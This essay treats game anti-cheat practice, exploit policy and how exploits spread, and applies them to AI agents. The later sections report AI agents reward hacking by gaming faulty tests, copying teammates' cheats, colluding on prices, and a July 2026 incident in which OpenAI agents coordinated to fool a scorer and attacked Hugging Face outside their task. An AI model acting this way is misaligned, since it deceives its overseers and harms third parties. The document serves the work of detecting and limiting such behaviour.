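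One response is to retrain the detector often. GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*, the official summary of McDonald's talk, reports that VACnet learned to detect new cheating behaviours within hours and that some types of cheat fell by a factor of a hundred. Lee and colleagues' system correlated players' bot probabilities with those from the previous period. A sudden change in the correlation triggered retraining, and staff received a warning if the AUC fell below 0.9.

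Operators can also measure behaviour that is hard for a bot to change without becoming less effective. A gold-farming bot could vary its actions to lower its self-similarity and escape detection, but it would probably earn less, since the accounts that repeated themselves most in Lee and colleagues' data also tended to earn the most.

A third response is to detect cheaters immediately but ban them later, often many at a time. A cheat's maker might change eight things in a new version, one of which triggers a ban. The maker can find the cause in three tests by trying half of the remaining changes each time. This takes three hours if each ban takes an hour, but six weeks if each takes two weeks. Testing all eight changes in parallel on separate accounts, which cost about $2 each in League of Legends, would still take two weeks with the longer delay.

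According to mirageofpenguins, Riot Games blocks many cheats immediately, but when blocking one would reveal the detection method, it records the cheat and acts later. Riot also hides traps in the game. Each trap works only once, because cheat makers examine the resulting bans and soon find it. Riot's *Vanguard x VALORANT* lists delayed suspensions of repeat offenders separately from bans for detected cheats and bans after manual review.

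Delay also gives staff time to gather evidence. Honest friends may move together for an evening, so BotTRep's reviewers watch groups over many sessions. During the delay, other players still face the cheats, and bots keep earning. With a duplication exploit like the one in EVE Online, even a short delay could do a lot of damage.

A burst of bans can result from staff schedules rather than a planned wave. Riot once banned 35,000 League of Legends accounts in just under 48 hours because its anti-cheat staff had returned from their summer break, according to Riot Games' *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective*.

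### AI agents that naturally act alike

Cheating is in some ways easier to detect in AI agents than in human players. It may be much more common, which makes flags more reliable. In the Avalon-M1 audit that found solutions copied from GitHub, more than a third of sessions involved cheating. At that rate, if a detector caught 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other sessions, about 98 per cent of its flags would be correct. Mistakes also do less harm, because the operator can usually discard a training session and run another.

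Collusion between AI agents is harder to detect, because much of the evidence used in games depends on unrelated players behaving differently. In the first game in the 2026 BotTRep study, characters in the same group averaged 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale of how much their movements overlapped, while random pairs scored about 0.005. But two copies of a language model with the same instructions and information may make the same choices without any contact. If separate copies act alike 90 per cent of the time and colluding copies 95 per cent, seeing two copies act alike multiplies the odds that they are colluding by only 1.06.

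A similar problem arose in the second game, where a built-in mode lets characters hunt automatically. Honest players who use it stay near one spot for hours, so reviewers don't treat staying together as enough evidence. They also examine login times, movement patterns and other records.

For AI agents, an operator could first run copies of the model in separate environments where they cannot communicate, and measure how often they agree. Only agreement above that level in the shared environment would count as evidence of collusion. A more direct test is to give one agent private information and see whether another agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the information has probably passed between them, though perhaps only through a public price or some other visible action.

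One-sided transfers should remain useful evidence of collusion, since similarity between agents doesn't by itself explain why one would repeatedly give goods to another. But agents on the same team may have good reason to share. Payment details and network addresses help to link game accounts, but they are little help when one laboratory runs every agent.

An operator who checks agents one at a time can also miss a joint plan. Suppose a marketplace investigates any agent that buys more than 10 per cent of the supply of a good in a day. Twelve agents could buy 8 per cent each and together control 96 per cent of the supply without triggering an investigation. To catch this, the operator has to add up purchases by group, but 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three.

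It is more practical to start with records of contact, such as messages, transfers and shared files, and then check the combined behaviour of the agents those records connect. Indirect contact matters too, because two agents that never exchange a message may both write to the same file. Groups can be very large, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents' own transcripts may be unreliable, so the environment should keep these records itself.

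## Deciding whether a strategy is an exploit or fair play

Players of EVE Online may ram another player's ship to stop it from escaping, but they may not ram a ship out of a starbase's protective force field unless they have access rights to that field. Both rulings appear in the game's *Known & Declared Exploits*, which lists banned practices and tactics that players often mistakenly report as exploits. A detector could find both kinds of collision, but it could not classify them as fair or unfair without the rule, and no rule yet covers a newly discovered strategy. Somebody has to judge that strategy, and players, operators and designers have used very different standards.

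### Playing to win

David Sirlin, who built his gaming career on Street Fighter, thinks players should accept almost anything the game allows. In *Introducing...the Scrub*, he uses "scrub" for a player who follows rules that the game doesn't contain. A scrub might complain about an opponent who uses the same throw five times in a row, even though throws exist to beat people who only block. Sirlin replies that playing to win means doing whatever most improves the chance of winning. Most tactics that look unbeatable have counters, but players who refuse to use or face those tactics never find the counters.

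In *What Should Be Banned?*, Sirlin argues that a ban must be enforceable, discrete and warranted. A ban is enforceable if organisers can detect or prevent the tactic, and discrete if they can define the tactic completely. If a shooting game punishes anyone who stays in one place for three minutes, the best tactic may be to stay for 2 minutes 59 seconds. A ban on a Magic card is discrete because a deck either contains the card or doesn't.

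Sirlin thinks bans are very rarely warranted, even when a tactic depends on a bug. In Street Fighter Alpha 2, a bug made a very damaging combo unblockable if the opponent was standing. Attackers usually have to stand, so attacking seemed too dangerous until players realised that a well-timed move could knock the defender out of the combo. Alex Valle, who discovered the bug, kept it mostly secret until a tournament final against John Choi. *Stop Bugging Me* (Infil and blackadde, 2017) reports that Choi worked out what was happening and used the bug against Valle in the same set.

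Sirlin makes some exceptions. He would immediately ban a glitch that crashes the game or that only one side can use. He also supports the American ban on Akuma, a secret character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo whom most other characters could not beat. In less extreme cases, he wants anyone who asks for a ban to win several tournaments with the tactic first.

This advice comes from arcade games that nobody could patch, where a ban was a drastic step. Sirlin recognises that players of regularly patched games see rule changes as normal, and he tells developers to fix bugs when they can. In *Playing to Win*, he limits his argument to moves that are legal in tournaments, which excludes outside cheating software and physical attacks on an opponent.

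### What the operator intended

Companies that run online games usually judge a strategy by whether they intended the game to allow it. Blizzard's terms count using any in-game bug for an advantage as cheating, and the company can permanently ban an account for it without notice. Epic Games' glossary entry *exploit* defines the term as a design or programming flaw and describes winning by using one as poor sportsmanship. EVE's operators tell players to report faults immediately. They treat publishing instructions for abusing a fault as publishing an exploit, whether or not the fault is real.

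This standard lets an operator act before anyone has won a tournament or ruined a market. But players can't see what the designers had in mind. Sirlin objects that operators of some online games ban players who stayed within the rules but played in a way the designers hadn't planned.

Clear notices help players tell exploits from fair play. In February 2026, EVE Online's *Exploit Notification* (2026) prohibited players from using areas called deadspace pockets to put objects where nobody else could warp to them. It also gave examples of equipment that players could still use there, as long as others could reach it.

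### The fall of Band of Brothers

Raph Koster, the designer who wrote about Ultima Online's inflation, judges a strategy by whether it serves the purpose of the game. He applied this standard to a betrayal that destroyed Band of Brothers, one of EVE's most powerful alliances, in February 2009.

GoonSwarm, the main rival of Band of Brothers, ran a recruitment scam. It accepted new members, had them move their possessions to its station, then expelled them and kept the goods. One target was a second character belonging to Haargoth Agamar, a director in Band of Brothers. According to Engadget's *Further developments in EVE's 'Grand Theft Alliance' drama* (2009), Agamar decided he preferred GoonSwarm's company, revealed who he was and offered to help.

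By GoonSwarm's account, Agamar took more than a dozen capital ships and emptied his corporation's wallet. *Delve War II Begins* (Svarthol, 2009) reports that a second director, Arkannen, then allegedly closed the alliance by expelling every corporation in it. Engadget attributes the expulsions to Agamar. GoonSwarm registered a new corporation as Band of Brothers so that its enemies couldn't reuse the name. The old alliance also lost its legal hold on its territory and much of its defensive machinery as a result.

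CCP let the Band of Brothers coup in Eve Online stand, according to GamesBrief's *The impact of Eve Online's Band of Brothers coup* (2009). Some players called it an exploit because they thought one person should not be able to destroy the work of thousands. In *The EVE upset*, Koster argues that CCP should want this to happen. New players join large groups for safety, so large alliances keep growing. Losing members at random hardly weakens these alliances, but they can break apart if they lose a hub that connects many smaller groups.

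Koster cites Shadowbane, another game about conflict, where single guilds came to own entire servers and the game became boring. He argues that EVE is fun because of the struggle, so its empires have to fall. This empire probably wouldn't have fallen if the traitor had been unable to empty the accounts or close the alliance.

Readers raised good objections. One said that hundreds of people's work should not disappear in seconds, and another warned that events like this drive players away. But a member of a former Band of Brothers corporation wrote that it still had most of its assets and that its members were enjoying the fight. Koster agreed that the social group would survive, which suggests that the betrayal did less to overturn EVE's power structure than he had first argued.

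His argument that the game needs large alliances to fall would also justify stealing a password, which could bring one down as well as a traitor could. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Internet Spaceships Super Drama* considers the spies' tactic valid because, though they had lied, they had not hacked any accounts. Dianabolic, the head of one of the defeated corporations, took a similar view. He said that if an investigation found nothing improper, his side would have nothing to say except "good game".

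### Accidents that developers kept

Developers sometimes decide that an unintended strategy makes their game better. In the shooting game Quake, players learned to fire a rocket at the floor as they jumped, so the blast threw them much higher. Craddock's *25 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Quake* reports that John Romero, who led the game's design, found out about the technique when players sent in a recording.

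According to Speed Demos Archive, developer John Cash said the trick was so "cool" that they had to leave it in. While making Quake II, the level designers looked for ways to reward players who jumped off exploding barrels. Yet the same studio had refused to keep strafe-running, a bug that made players faster in its earlier game Doom. Cash said the team simply wrote the code correctly for Quake.

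Combos in Street Fighter II also began as an accident. The developers had loosened the timing for special moves to make them easier to perform. As a side effect, a player who landed an ordinary attack could go straight into a special move. *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'* (Rose, 2013) quotes the lead designer, Akira Nishitani, as saying the team found this interesting and saw no sign that it caused bugs. They kept it, and combos became a standard part of fighting games.

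Players can also help persuade a reluctant developer to keep an exploit. Strafe jumping, a way to exceed Quake's normal speed limit, came from an error in how the game calculated movement. In June 1999, the programmer John Carmack tried to stop it in Quake III by adding a quarter-second delay between jumps. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News*, he reversed the change within hours because he disliked its side effects and players had convinced him that being able to jump again immediately might matter.

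The studio's level designers later built the technique into their maps. *What is Strafe Jumping?*, by Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, reports that a difficult jump on one map gets a player to a powerful gun in under 3 seconds instead of 10 to 15.

These stories are a biased sample, because people celebrate the accidents that turned out well. In Street Fighter Alpha 3, a bug let some characters continue a combo indefinitely, so the victim could spend most of a round unable to act. Infil and blackadde think it was bad for the game. *Fiddling While Quake Burns* (2017), by the Quake speedrunners QDQ, argues that an unexpected bug becomes a feature when using it adds to the game. That seems right, but an operator still needs a way to tell whether using a bug adds to the game.

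### Four tests

Four questions cover most of what these positions have in common. The answers below are judgements about cases from games:

| Strategy | Does it create value from nothing? | Is there a counter? | Does it shrink the range of viable play? | Does it harm people who did not consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVE's starbase bug | Yes | No | Probably, for honest producers | Yes |
| Betrayal of Band of Brothers | No, it moved existing goods | Yes, give fewer people control | Probably not | Disputed |
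| Akuma in tournaments | No | Not for most characters | Yes | No |
| Rocket jumping | No | Yes | No | No |

**Does it create value from nothing?** Games routinely create goods, for instance when a player kills a monster, so the test is whether someone gets them without spending or risking what the rules require. Habitat's arbitrage fails this test even though every sale was legal. So does the 2012 EVE exploit that earned five players trillions of ISK. Engadget reports that they raised the market price of an item hardly anyone bought, then destroyed ships full of it. The game awarded loyalty points based on the inflated price, so they got billions of points for almost nothing. CCP fixed the problem before deciding whether to call it an exploit. This is often sensible, because a developer can repair a flaw without first judging the players.

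**Is there a counter?** A useful counter is one that the affected players have the resources and time to use. Several of EVE's declared exploits leave them without one. In one case, a pilot runs a device that should leave them exposed while they sit safely inside a force field. Redfox's *Exploiting*, a support page from another operator, gives using a bug against players who cannot defend themselves as an example of exploiting.

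Copying a strategy is a weaker kind of counter. In Super Puzzle Fighter II Turbo, a bug called the diamond trick was almost impossible to beat without using it too. Sirlin still defends it, because players could use their own diamond to cancel an opponent's and the game remained interesting. Copying would not have helped with EVE's starbase bug, because it would have created more free goods and made the damage worse.

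**Does the strategy reduce the number of viable options?** In *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 1*, Sirlin calls a game balanced if a reasonably large number of options are viable, especially for experts. An unintended strategy can increase that number. In Capcom vs. SNK 2, a bug that made many special moves invincible gave some weaker characters a better chance, though the strongest characters also benefited.

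**Does it harm people who did not consent?** People who join a game accept some harm from other players, but only within limits they could reasonably know about. EVE's operators allow constant declarations of war against player corporations, partly because anyone can avoid these wars by staying in a corporation run by the game. Joining a game does not imply consent to having a password stolen. Consent is harder to judge in cases like the Band of Brothers alliance, where ordinary members may have known that betrayal was possible but not that one or two directors could close the whole alliance.

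An operator should usually act quickly when a strategy creates value from nothing or harms people who did not consent, because the damage grows with delay. If the only complaint is that a strategy has no counter or crowds out others, the operator has more reason to wait and measure.

### The effective number of strategies

An operator can measure the range of play from the share of players who use each strategy. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

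H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and the effective number of strategies is exp(H). Ecologists use the same measure for the diversity of species. Four equally common strategies give exactly 4. If one strategy has 85 per cent of the players and three others have 5 per cent each, H is about 0.59 and the effective number is 1.8. The game still has four strategies, but it has about as much variety as one with slightly fewer than two equally common ones.

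The result depends on how the operator defines a strategy. If the 85 per cent is made up of five almost identical decks at 17 per cent each, counting them separately raises the effective number from 1.8 to 7.1. Many rare strategies can also hide a dominant one. With one strategy at 70 per cent and thirty others at 1 per cent each, the effective number is 5.1, so the operator should also report the largest share.

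A low effective number may only mean that nobody has found a counter yet. Suppose some players in the 85 per cent example discover that one of the rare strategies beats the popular one. The shares might move to 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent, which would raise the effective number to 3.7 without a rule change. Banning the popular strategy in the first week would have prevented players from discovering the counter.

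A high effective number can also mislead. In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, X, the number is still about 3.6 when 7 per cent of the population plays X. It falls to about 1.1 when X reaches 99 per cent, and it won't recover, because X has no counter. To check whether a counter exists, an operator can use a response oracle to search for a strategy that beats the current mix. Finding one is a reason to wait, while a long search that finds nothing strengthens the case for a repair.

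Sirlin's borderline case is Old Sagat, another strong character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo. Top players disagree about whether he is the best character, but he easily beats about half the others. Top Japanese players mostly avoid him by informal agreement, and several characters that are rare in American tournaments do well in Japan. After ten years of evidence, Sirlin was still not sure that a ban was justified.

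Removing one strong option can increase variety. Suppose a game has ten characters. The strongest has 40 per cent of the players, four others have 15 per cent each, and nobody uses the remaining five. The effective number of characters is 4.5. If the operator removes the strongest character and players spread evenly over the other nine, the effective number doubles to 9. In practice, players might move to the next strongest character instead, so the operator has to measure again after the change.

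### When the players are AI agents

Winning is the point of a tournament, but the score in a training environment is only a proxy for what the operator wants. A reinforcement learning agent trained on that score already plays much as Sirlin recommends. In Avalon-M1's compiler task, for example, the lookup table earned reward without the intended work, which is the training equivalent of creating value from nothing.

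Waiting for a counter would not have helped either, because a fixed grader doesn't adapt and more training would only have made the trick more common. Street Fighter players look for counters because they want to stop losing. Waiting makes more sense in environments where agents compete and can learn to respond.

Consent matters mostly for people outside the environment. When agents break into a real website, they affect owners who never agreed to take part, even if the operator's rules allow it. People who later rely on the trained model can also be harmed if it has learned to cheat.

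If a strategy harms nobody outside the environment, whether to keep it depends on the environment's purpose. Suppose agents in a simulated market learn to cooperate to keep prices high. Researchers studying how collusion emerges should leave the behaviour alone and record it. A company training agents to trade for customers must stop rewarding it. A team running a benchmark of honest trading should exclude profits from collusion from the score but could report how often agents colluded. Operators should write down the purpose before the agents start, because afterwards they can easily relabel a broken training run as a study of emergence.

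Even researchers studying emergence may need to fix a bug if it crowds out everything they wanted to observe. They can save the environment's state, fix the bug in some copies and leave it in others, then compare the effective number of strategies. American and Japanese tournaments accidentally provided a similar comparison with Old Sagat, but the players differed in other ways too. With AI agents, every copy can start from the same saved state. The researchers would still need several copies of each version, because learning can go differently in each copy by chance.

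## How exploits spread, and how to slow them

Once an operator decides that a strategy is an exploit, they need to keep others from adopting it before a fix is ready. People and agents pick up exploits in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Route | What the records show | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Users with no contact start doing the same thing | Repairing the flaw, or removing the reason to look for it |
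| Copying | New users had recently seen the exploit work | Hiding the exploit, or warning people off it |
| Organised sharing | Users exchange methods and divide up the work | Closing the channel, or rewarding members who report it |

A simple model shows why the route matters. Let x be the share of the population that uses the exploit, p the rate at which non-users find it alone, and q the rate at which they pick it up from users. The share grows at the rate

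dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

This is the Bass model, which market researchers use to forecast sales of new products. Suppose non-users find an exploit at a rate of 1 per cent a day (p = 0.01) and copying is fast (q = 0.5). Half the population will be using it after about 8 days. Making the exploit ten times harder to find delays this only to day 12, while stopping all copying delays it to day 69. But if non-users find the exploit at a rate of 20 per cent a day, half the population will be using it after about 2 days, and stopping all copying delays this by little more than a day.

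### Cheating among friends on Steam

Steam is Valve's service for buying and playing PC games, and its users can list each other as friends. When Valve's anti-cheat system catches someone, it puts a permanent public mark on their profile. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) covers about 12.5 million accounts, of which 720,469 had the mark. These players had mostly used forbidden software, such as aimbots. An exploit in a game's own rules should be easier to copy, because players don't have to buy or install anything.

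Cheaters had far more cheating friends than other players did. For about 70 per cent of cheaters, at least a tenth of their friends were also marked as cheaters, while nearly 70 per cent of other players had no marked friends. That could be because friends influence each other, or because people who are willing to cheat become friends.

To see which came first, Blackburn and colleagues divided the period after December 2009 into four 180-day intervals. In each interval, they compared newly marked players with an equal number of randomly chosen unmarked ones. The newly marked players had more friends who had been marked in earlier intervals.

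This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The dates show when somebody first noticed a mark, which could be long after the player began to cheat. The friendship data came from a single survey in 2011, so some friendships may have formed after both players had started cheating. Friends may also share a local culture. In the Nordic countries, 12.4 per cent of players had the mark, compared with 3.9 per cent in the United States, and about half of all friendships linked people less than 500 kilometres apart. Two Nordic friends would therefore be more likely than most pairs to both have the mark, even if neither had influenced the other.

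In *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun*, Zuo, Gandy and colleagues looked at who had played together instead of who were friends. They followed 167,432 Steam players for 32 days in 2015, and 91.5 per cent of the pairs who met did so only once. Players who had shared a match with cheaters whom Valve had not yet marked were more likely to be marked later themselves. Cheating teammates had more influence than cheating opponents. As the number of cheating teammates rose, the share of players who went on to cheat increased from 2.7 to 27.9 per cent.

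The higher figure is so large that some of these teammates were probably friends who already cheated together. Zuo and colleagues think influence is the better explanation, because other researchers have found that cheating spreads even where people can't choose their peers, such as at a military academy. They did not test this in their own data.

Their results also suggest a drawback to delaying bans. In the comparison with the largest difference, 0.1 per cent of players who had met someone with a visible mark went on to cheat, against 0.6 per cent of those who had not. If visible punishment deters people, an operator who delays bans to protect a detection method also lets other players see cheaters apparently going unpunished.

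### Strangers in PUBG

The best attempt to separate influence from friendship uses PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), a shooting game in which up to 100 people fight until one player or team is left. Players can choose their teammates, but the game picks their opponents at random. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analysed 1,146,941 matches played on a South Korean server in March 2019. Of the 1,975,877 players, the game's company banned 6,161 for cheating.

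The researchers looked for players who had seen others cheat, been killed by a cheater, or both, and who then started to cheat within a week. To estimate how many of these sequences would occur by chance, they shuffled the players' names within each match, so that someone else became the witness or the victim. They swapped cheaters only with cheaters and kept every player in the same team, so the shuffled matches had the same groups of like-minded friends as the real ones. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and counted the sequences each time.

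The real matches contained detectably more sequences than chance would predict only for players who had both seen cheaters and been killed by them. The evidence was clearest for players who had each experience at least twice.

This method can detect influence but not measure its strength. Kim and Tsvetkova also had to estimate when each player began to cheat, and for about half of the cheaters they assumed it started two days before the ban. Some victims may not have realised that their killer was cheating.

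The influence was clearly weak, though. About 1.19 million players shared at least one match with a cheater that month. Even if this contact had caused every case of cheating that ended in a ban, only about 1 in 190 of these players would have started cheating and been caught. Kim and Tsvetkova think the company's severe punishments help explain why cheating stayed so rare.

### What happens when an AI agent sees a cheat

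AI agents can copy each other far more easily. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting some agents once for each round they worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that gave the faulty test the answer it expected.

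In most of the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The label was usually automatic, and "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
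| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always by rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most worrying for an operator, because agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. A filter for duplicate code might not help either, because in one experiment every agent that cheated had written its own version.

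Many agents also found the cheat without copying it. In one experiment, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated with this sentence in their instructions, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

To study spread on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' previous work, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

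Vaid chose the agents' positions, and they all ran on the same model, so like-minded agents could not have sought each other out as Steam's players may have done. Part of the gap may still have another cause, because seeing honest teammates fail also encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

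Warnings from honest agents worked well unless the cheat was already labelled "accepted". When one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. But among agents who were warned, 82 per cent cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

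Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. An operator can therefore probably remove much of the effect by starting new agents, though notes can carry some of it over.

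Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the experiments and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

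More than 16,000 of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that the agents could not pass honestly, so cheating was probably more tempting than in an environment where good work earns a reward. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case of sharing occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to break into in the required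 way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a shared system where they could leave each other messages.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had taken part. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Early messages were often questions and requests, but agents soon began to share methods, and a few became coordinators and assigned work to the rest. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

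The agents did most of this work to fool the test's automatic scorer. Along with their methods, they had spread the mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded. OpenAI ran no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. On 11 July, after one agent reported an early success, the share of agents on the message board who were taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. About 700 agents took part in total.

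METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson quotes an agent that gave "peers doing it" as its justification for continuing.

An operator can't use the 90 per cent figure to estimate how often an ordinary agent would join. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and Anderson argues that those that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The same difficulty arises with Steam's friends. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, according to a researcher who spoke to METR. METR's staff had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and did not notice some of those agents' errors for some time.

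Sharing resumed within days after the agents' messages were erased. Agents had used a message board in June. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the shared system, which erased the board. Anderson writes that the company had not detected the board when it did this. By the end of 8 July, new agents had set up two more boards, and the agent that founded the larger one didn't know about the other. The agents still had impossible tasks and a shared system, so they found the same solution.

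### Identical choices without contact

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of copies of one model behaving alike. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Similar choices can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

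Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with the same costs would also reach the same price if they competed as hard as possible. An operator would have to check how far the price stayed above cost.

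These agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more. But a laboratory that trains thousands of copies of one model comes close to reproducing the experiments' conditions. Its agents could discover exploits independently so often that hiding an exploit would achieve little.

### Secrecy or disclosure

With human players, whether to hide an exploit or announce it depends largely on how long the repair will take. Suppose 200 of a game's 100,000 players use an exploit and the number grows by half each day. If the operator keeps quiet, there will be 450 users after a two-day repair and about 3,400 after a week-long one. Suppose also that if the operator told everyone about the exploit and threatened bans, only 1 per cent of players, or 1,000, would use it. The operator should then keep quiet if the repair will take two days and announce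 the exploit if it will take a week.

The operator has to estimate that 1 per cent from earlier announcements. The figure should be lower if the notice says what players must not do without explaining how to do it. Secrecy can slow the spread, but players who don't know about an exploit can't report it. The secrecy of EVE's starbase exploiters, for example, helped hide the bug from CCP.

Hiding an exploit from other AI agents means keeping it out of the records they read. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Vaid did not test removing rejected cheats from the record altogether, but this seems a sensible further step, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated.

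A warning takes little effort to send, and Vaid's results suggest sending it before any cheat has won approval. But most of the agents that received warnings could already see the cheat. A warning that names the flaw might give the idea to agents that hadn't noticed it, so an operator should first try it on a few isolated copies of the agents. Kim and Tsvetkova suggest concentrating on players who have both seen cheaters and lost to them.

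### Rewarding reports

Rewards for reporting exploits should work best against organised sharing, because any member of a group could inform. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the exploit in a given month, the chance that the group is exposed that month is about 10 per cent for a group of 5 and about 76 per cent for a group of 70.

That calculation assumes members decide independently, but copies of one model may not. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent in the July incident tried to report or stop the group. Agents also need somebody to report to. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told the rest of their group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

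In training, the size of the reward for reporting a faulty task matters too. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, and the operator catches 30 per cent of cheats and gives those no points. Cheating then earns 0.7 points on average, so a correct report has to earn more than that. If it earns zero, as a failed test usually does, training will favour the cheat. The operator also has to check the reports, or agents will learn to call every difficult task impossible.

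### Separating groups

Dividing agents into isolated groups limits how far one discovery can spread, but it helps little when many groups find the exploit independently. Suppose an operator divides 10,000 agents into 100 isolated groups of 100, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit on any day. After ten days, about 10 of the groups will have found it. If the daily chance is 1 in 100, about 63 groups will have found it on the first day.

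The groups also have to stay isolated from each other. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they communicated through a system it had provided for another purpose. The collusion test that gives one agent private information would also reveal leaks between groups.

Separating agents may also prevent some useful work. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in software while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that searched alone. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, they found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so an operator who allowed only one method would have missed many. Anthropic also suggests that a shared forum might help with flooded queues, since agents could use it to agree on limits. The July incident is a reason to have people or a separate model read what agents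 post there.

### Removing impossible tasks

Removing impossible tasks would give agents one less reason to look for exploits, so it could reduce spread by all three routes. It would not stop all cheating, since the Avalon-M1 audits found that agents also exploit tasks they could do honestly. Nobody has rerun the July test without its impossible targets, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

If a task has a known correct solution, the operator can easily check the task by running that solution through the grader. If the solution fails, either the task or the grader is faulty. This check would have caught every faulty test in Vaid's experiments. It doesn't work for tasks without a known solution, such as many hacking targets, where even experts may struggle to tell an impossible task from a hard one. For those, the operator can limit how long an agent keeps trying, and let it stop and report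 that it found no solution without scoring worse than an agent that submits a wrong answer.

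## Choosing a repair and dealing with the gains

Slowing an exploit gives the operator time to repair it, but the repair is only one of several jobs. Doing them in the wrong order can destroy evidence or let users win back the gains they have just lost. A sensible order is:

1. Limit the damage, for instance by closing the market where users would sell the proceeds.
2. Preserve the logs and save a copy of the environment's current state, since a restart or a repair can erase both.
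3. Repair the cause. Staff reproduce the exploit on a test copy, fix it, and confirm that it no longer works.
4. Search for the same fault elsewhere, because programmers reuse code and repeat assumptions.
5. Deal with the gains.
6. Decide on sanctions. Taking back duplicated money only requires a record of where it went, but a ban should require evidence that the person knew what they were doing.
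7. Publish what happened, once the repair is running everywhere.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | Speed | Side effects | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the mechanism | Hours to weeks | Few, if staff test it well | It fixes one symptom and leaves the underlying fault |
| Change a number | Minutes to hours | Honest users get the same worse deal | The exploit still works but pays less |
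| Forbid the behaviour | Immediate | Honest users worry about breaking the rule by accident | Some users ignore the rule, and staff can't catch them all |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature | Other code fails without it, or the exploit returns with it |

The speeds are rough. An operator often needs a quick repair to limit the damage and a slower one to correct the mechanism.

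In 2021, Amazon Games used several of these repairs in New World, an online role-playing game. According to the company's statement, reposted in Icy Veins' *Developer Blog on Most Current New World Issues*, it fixed an invulnerability bug the day it learned of it. It also changed a number, removing the gold from fishing chests because of bots, and acknowledged that this made fishing less attractive to everyone.

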